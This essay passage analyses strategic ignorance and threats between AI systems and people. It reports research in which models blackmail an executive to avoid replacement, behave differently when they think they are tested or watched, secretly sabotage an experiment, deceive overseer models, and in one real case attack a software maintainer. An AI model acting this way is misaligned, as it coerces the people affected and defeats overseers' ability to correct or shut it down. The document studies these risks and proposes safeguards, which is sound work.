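Suppose an AI could learn 1,000 things, each worth 5 units a year to it, but three of them would each expose it to threats that make it lose 20 units a year. It should learn only the other 997, because skipping those three gives up 15 units a year and avoids losing 60. If it later grows so strong that each threat makes it lose only 2, it should learn those three too. Its behaviour would hardly change, because it was already learning nearly everything. We can therefore infer very little from an AI's general desire for knowledge about whether it would avoid a few dangerous facts.

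Great intelligence makes ignorance harder to maintain. An AI that refuses to read a rival's offer may be able to predict it from earlier offers. The rival can guess this, so it has less reason to believe the AI is ignorant. Strategic inability is easier to maintain, because nobody, however clever, can work out a long random password from other information.

AI might be better at strategic ignorance than people. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that an AI system could credibly commit to erasing private information, whereas people and organisations can't reliably forget things on purpose. But somebody would have to check that the system hadn't kept a copy, and software can easily copy information.

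### AI models that threaten people

Researchers have seen AI models make threats, mostly in simulations. For *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played an email agent at a fictional company and learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Nobody told the model to blackmail him, but the emails implied that nothing else would stop the replacement.

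In one version, the model faced replacement and had instructions to pursue a goal that the company was abandoning. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. When the model faced replacement without a goal conflict, most rates were lower, but Opus 4 still blackmailed him in 86% of runs. No model blackmailed him when it faced neither replacement nor a goal conflict. Telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its rate from 96% to 37%.

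The scenario is artificial, and models may notice this. When Anthropic asked Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of runs when it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it said it was being tested. What a model writes may not match what it "believes", but the gap suggests that such tests can understate the problem.

Some newer models behave much better. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Anthropic first trained an experimental model on examples of declining similar temptations, but this only reduced its misbehaviour rate across three tests from 22% to 15%. Adding ethical reasoning to the examples reduced it to 3%. A far smaller set of examples, in which the model advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well.

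*From 8B to Frontier* (2026) reports a rerun of the blackmail test on 22 models from nine developers, with 100 runs per condition. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three recent Claude models blackmailed in 0–1% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 95% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99%, though adding safety instructions lowered DeepSeek's rate to 64%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly identified the scenario as a test, so some of the improvement may come from models recognizing tests better.

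A model that passes the blackmail test can still misbehave in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated AI laboratory in which models run an experiment they had previously objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did something covert in one. Ten other models did nothing covert in a combined 200 runs, although many interfered openly. The researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted this one using only a few of the models, so the rates don't rank the models fairly.

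In one real case, an AI agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, after he rejected its code. Lynch and colleagues describe this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

### Threats against AI models

It is harder to tell how well threats work on AI. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) threatened to punch five models, report them to human resources or shut them down if they got a question wrong. The questions included 198 at PhD level, which each model answered 25 times under every prompt. The threats made no meaningful difference overall. One threat, written as an email about shutting the model down, made two Gemini models do worse because they responded to the email instead of the question.

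These models are old now. They were also already trying to do what the threats demanded, so the threats could change little. A better test would be whether a threat can make a model do something it would otherwise refuse.

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran such a test between AI models in *Inter-Agent Influence*. One model asked another, its overseer, to approve something that broke written rules, such as code with a security flaw. In the coercion runs, the first model had tools for threatening and inflicting harm. Some of these tools caused operational trouble for the overseer, and others put a named person's reputation or finances at risk. They ran each version 100 times for every pair of models in every scenario. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the approval rate.

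| Method | All runs with the instruction | Runs where the model tried the method and broke no rules |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Persuasion | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Coercion | 5.7 | 15.0 |

Coercion did worst in both columns. The 15-point figure is probably too high, because the runs where a model chose to make threats may differ in other ways. An alternative estimate puts the effect at about 6 points, but even that includes the benefit of asking again, since a refusal ended the ordinary runs but not the others. The overseeing models never gave a threat as their reason for approving. In a separate test where two models negotiated a meeting time, more negotiations ended without a deal, which largely cancelled any gains from coercion.

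Models also resisted threats when they played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 329 turns in all. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from signalling to actual attacks. No model chose to give in or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence.

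In crisis games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear arsenal but lost every game against the other two models. It repeatedly promised and showed restraint, so they learned that they could escalate safely. In games with a deadline, it became willing to use nuclear weapons and won 75% of the time. Being able to retaliate gives a target little protection if everybody expects that it won't.

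These were only 21 games, and the models were playing national leaders in contests where conceding usually meant losing. They may behave differently as office assistants. The results also concern models that were unwilling, rather than unable, to comply. The overseeing models could have approved the bad code at any time, so a threatener still had some reason to try. When a threatener doesn't expect resistance, a stubborn target may suffer the harm anyway, and in the nuclear games this often led to further escalation.

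### How present systems compare with people

Present AI systems don't outmatch people in the sense the argument requires, though they are better than most people at many kinds of work. They fall short in all four parts of the power gap.

AI models can't reliably prevent what people might do to them. A developer can shut a model down or retrain it, as Anthropic did when it trained blackmail out of its newer models. Developers can also partly inspect their models, for example by reading the reasoning that many of them write before acting. But that reasoning may not reflect what produced the behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that its audits can't yet rule out scenarios in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action by itself.

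Models have some power to retaliate. An agent that can read a company's email and change its code could leak secrets or ruin months of work. But it would be using access that people had given it and could normally withdraw.

Software is easier to replace than people, since an AI that loses one copy of itself can carry on with another. But that copy needs a computer to run on, and the largest models need data centres full of chips that people make, power and repair. Anthropic mentions experiments suggesting that smaller models could be only months away from copying themselves onto devices such as smart ovens. This would make those models harder to switch off, although the devices would not replace a data centre.

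Finally, AI still needs human consent. Developers decide whether to release a model, customers decide what to let it do, and both can change their minds.

Present models also have little opportunity to choose ignorance. Developers select their training data, and developers and customers decide which files and tools a model can use. A model can decline to open a file during a task, but that is a very small part of choosing what to know.

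### Rivals of similar strength

A future AI could outmatch people in every respect and still have to worry about other AIs. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless it cares enough about its reputation. So it wants to commit before it learns what its rival has committed to. In the game of chicken, for example, a driver who learns that the other has thrown out their steering wheel has to swerve.

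An AI with nothing to fear from people might still need to protect itself from a single equally powerful rival, and ignorance of that rival's commitments could then be very valuable.

The danger is that two AIs make conflicting commitments without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two that have each resolved to punish bullying but use different rules to decide which requests are fair. Suppose they have 100 computers to divide, and the first AI can use all of them but the second can use only 50. One rule, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the division with the largest product of gains, which is 50 each. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have used, which is about 67 for the first and 33 for the second. If each AI has adopted the rule that favours it, their demands add up to about 117, so each regards the other as a bully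 and is committed to fighting it.

Kokotajlo argues that even very intelligent agents could be this foolish, because the pressure to commit early could make them act before they had thought it through. They could also make drastic commitments more easily than people can, by rewriting their own code. He isn't certain that this will be a serious problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that superintelligent AIs could avoid the problem by not simulating each other until they had committed. But its author then found a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the solution might stop a small conflict between commitments from becoming a disaster.

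The possibility of rival AIs therefore limits the argument from Bostrom's paper but doesn't overturn it. An AI could have good reason to ignore another AI's demands and no reason to ignore ours. But it may not know whether it is dealing with humans or another AI. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence might even suspect that it is in a simulation run by another superintelligence.

### An AI whose reasoning others can read

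An AI whose reasoning people can read might seem to need strategic ignorance more than most targets. It can't bluff, because a threatener who sees that it would give in will go ahead. But it can prove that it doesn't know something, which the kidnapped cryptocurrency holder couldn't do.

But reading somebody's mind doesn't give you the power to hurt them. If people can do an AI very little harm, it can let them see that it has understood their threat and will refuse.

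A readable AI also has a better commitment device than ignorance. Bostrom suggests that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify this. It could then read every demand it receives and still be believed when it promises not to give in to threats. The company in the envelope game could likewise open the envelope and cooperate even if the cost was high. Ignorance is more useful to people because we can't change our goals at will or show them to anybody.

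Developers currently can't verify a model's goals this well. If a model promises never to give in, a threatener has to judge that promise from the model's written reasoning and past behaviour, and may decide to test it.

### A goal that is cheap to damage

An AI that is very hard to hurt may still care about things that are easy to damage. If it wanted to preserve every old wooden church, anyone with matches could threaten to burn one. An AI that cares about people has the same weakness, since a criminal can threaten to kill a hostage. The threatened harm stays high however strong the AI becomes, so a kind AI might be easier to extort than one that cares only about something nobody can damage, such as the decimals of pi.

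Ignorance is a poor defence for a capable AI. If it never learned about hostages, nobody could use them to pressure it, but it couldn't rescue them either. It would do better to prevent the kidnapping or become known for never paying ransoms, although that reputation doesn't help a hostage whose kidnapper hasn't heard about it.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, test another possibility. Suppose Alice wants Bob to leave a market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob tells his AI agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn her money instead. The agent gives in as often as before, but if it refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

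Suppose there is a 20% chance of a threat each year, the agent refuses half the time, and carrying out the threat does 100 units of damage to Bob. He loses an average of 10 units a year from threats that Alice carries out. If all the threats move to the surrogate goal, this loss drops to zero. The surrogate goal makes threats less harmful but, unlike a time-delay safe, does not make them less profitable, so Bob still loses whatever his agent concedes.

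Oesterheld and colleagues tried four ways of giving language models a surrogate goal and tested them on 101 scenarios. Simply explaining the goal in a prompt worked much worse than further training or a three-step procedure. In the procedure, the model checks whether it faces a surrogate threat, translates any such threat into the corresponding ordinary one, and responds to the translation without seeing the original. This procedure had the fewest side effects in other situations.

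This protects people only if Alice believes that the agent cares whether she burns money. She also has to be indifferent between the two threats, so it wouldn't get an arsonist who hates churches to burn banknotes instead.

### While AI still needs people

An AI that still needs people may want to reassure them. In Anthropic's simulation, the model could blackmail the executive only because it had read about his affair. A company might be more willing to use an email agent that couldn't see private messages, or one that provably deleted them. An AI that wanted more work would then have a reason to give up that access if it could. Hammond and colleagues expect that people will trust AI agents little by default, and that this could prevent many beneficial deals.

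This reason lasts only as long as the AI needs the other side's consent, as with the company in the envelope game. An AI that gradually took over its own power supply and repairs might stop needing that consent without anybody noticing. In Bostrom's more extreme warning, an AI that wants to calculate pi might behave well while that served its goal, and turn on humanity as soon as it expected to calculate more decimals by doing so.

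Good behaviour under observation is therefore weak evidence about what an AI will do later. In *From 8B to Frontier*, GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 71% of runs when told that a compliance team would review its actions, and in about 95% when told that nobody would. The warning may have reminded it of the rules, but the improvement would look the same if it were only trying to avoid being caught. Withholding dangerous access from an AI is safer than relying on it not to use that access.

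### People who can't comply with an AI

If AI becomes the stronger side, people may want the pharmacy clerk's kind of protection. In the blackmail test, Claude demanded that the executive cancel a shutdown due at 5 p.m. If the company's systems hadn't let anyone cancel a scheduled shutdown, and the emails had made this clear, Claude would have gained nothing by persuading him to try.

Such a lock could be real, as long as no administrator had an override, and it would be easy to show to an AI that reads the company's documents. But the AI could make a different demand, such as that the executive copy it to an outside computer before the shutdown. It may also gain from the harm itself. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed the executive's wife about the affair so that a personal crisis would distract him from the shutdown. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told all the employees, hoping to destroy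 his credibility. Even with the cancel button locked, either message could still serve a purpose if the model thought it could stop the shutdown another way.

The lock would also stop people from cancelling a mistaken shutdown. Suppose one shutdown in 50 is a mistake and costs the company $10,000 if nobody can cancel it. The lock then costs an average of $200 per shutdown. If the AI has a 1% chance of successfully blackmailing somebody into keeping it running, and this would cost $50,000, the lock saves an average of $500. If better training reduces that chance to 0.1%, the lock saves only $50, which is less than it costs. It could still be worth having if the AI could do far more damage by staying on.

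Some irreversible devices are much more dangerous than this one. Hammond and colleagues discuss the Soviet system known as Dead Hand, which was designed to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Once it had started, anyone trying to stop it would have had little chance. A device that can only turn an AI off fails more safely, unless people depend on that AI to run something like a hospital.

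Being unable to comply can also protect people from lies. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, an instruction to deceive raised approvals more than five times as much as an instruction to coerce. The overseers were AI models, so people may react differently. But an employee who can't cancel a shutdown can't be tricked into cancelling it. The AI could still trick somebody into never scheduling it.

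One company's lock won't protect everyone else. An AI that needs computing power can look for a data centre whose staff can provide it, just as a robber can go to the pharmacy next door. Governments might therefore have to require such locks everywhere, as they did with the secret ballot. But an AI with enough influence over a government could get it to forbid the locks, much as states have acted against encryption.

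All of these locks work only if the AI needs a person to do something for it. An AI that could cancel its own shutdown wouldn't have to blackmail anybody. People would need to install the locks while they could still control the AI, and the locks would stop helping once it could act without people.
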